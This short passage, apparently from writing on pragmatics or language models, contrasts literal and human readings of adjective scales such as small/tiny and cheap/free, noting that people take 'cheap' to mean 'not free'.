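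With adjectives, a literal answer can match the human one, as it does for small/tiny, but for cheap/free it looks like a misunderstanding, because people take "cheap" to mean "not free."
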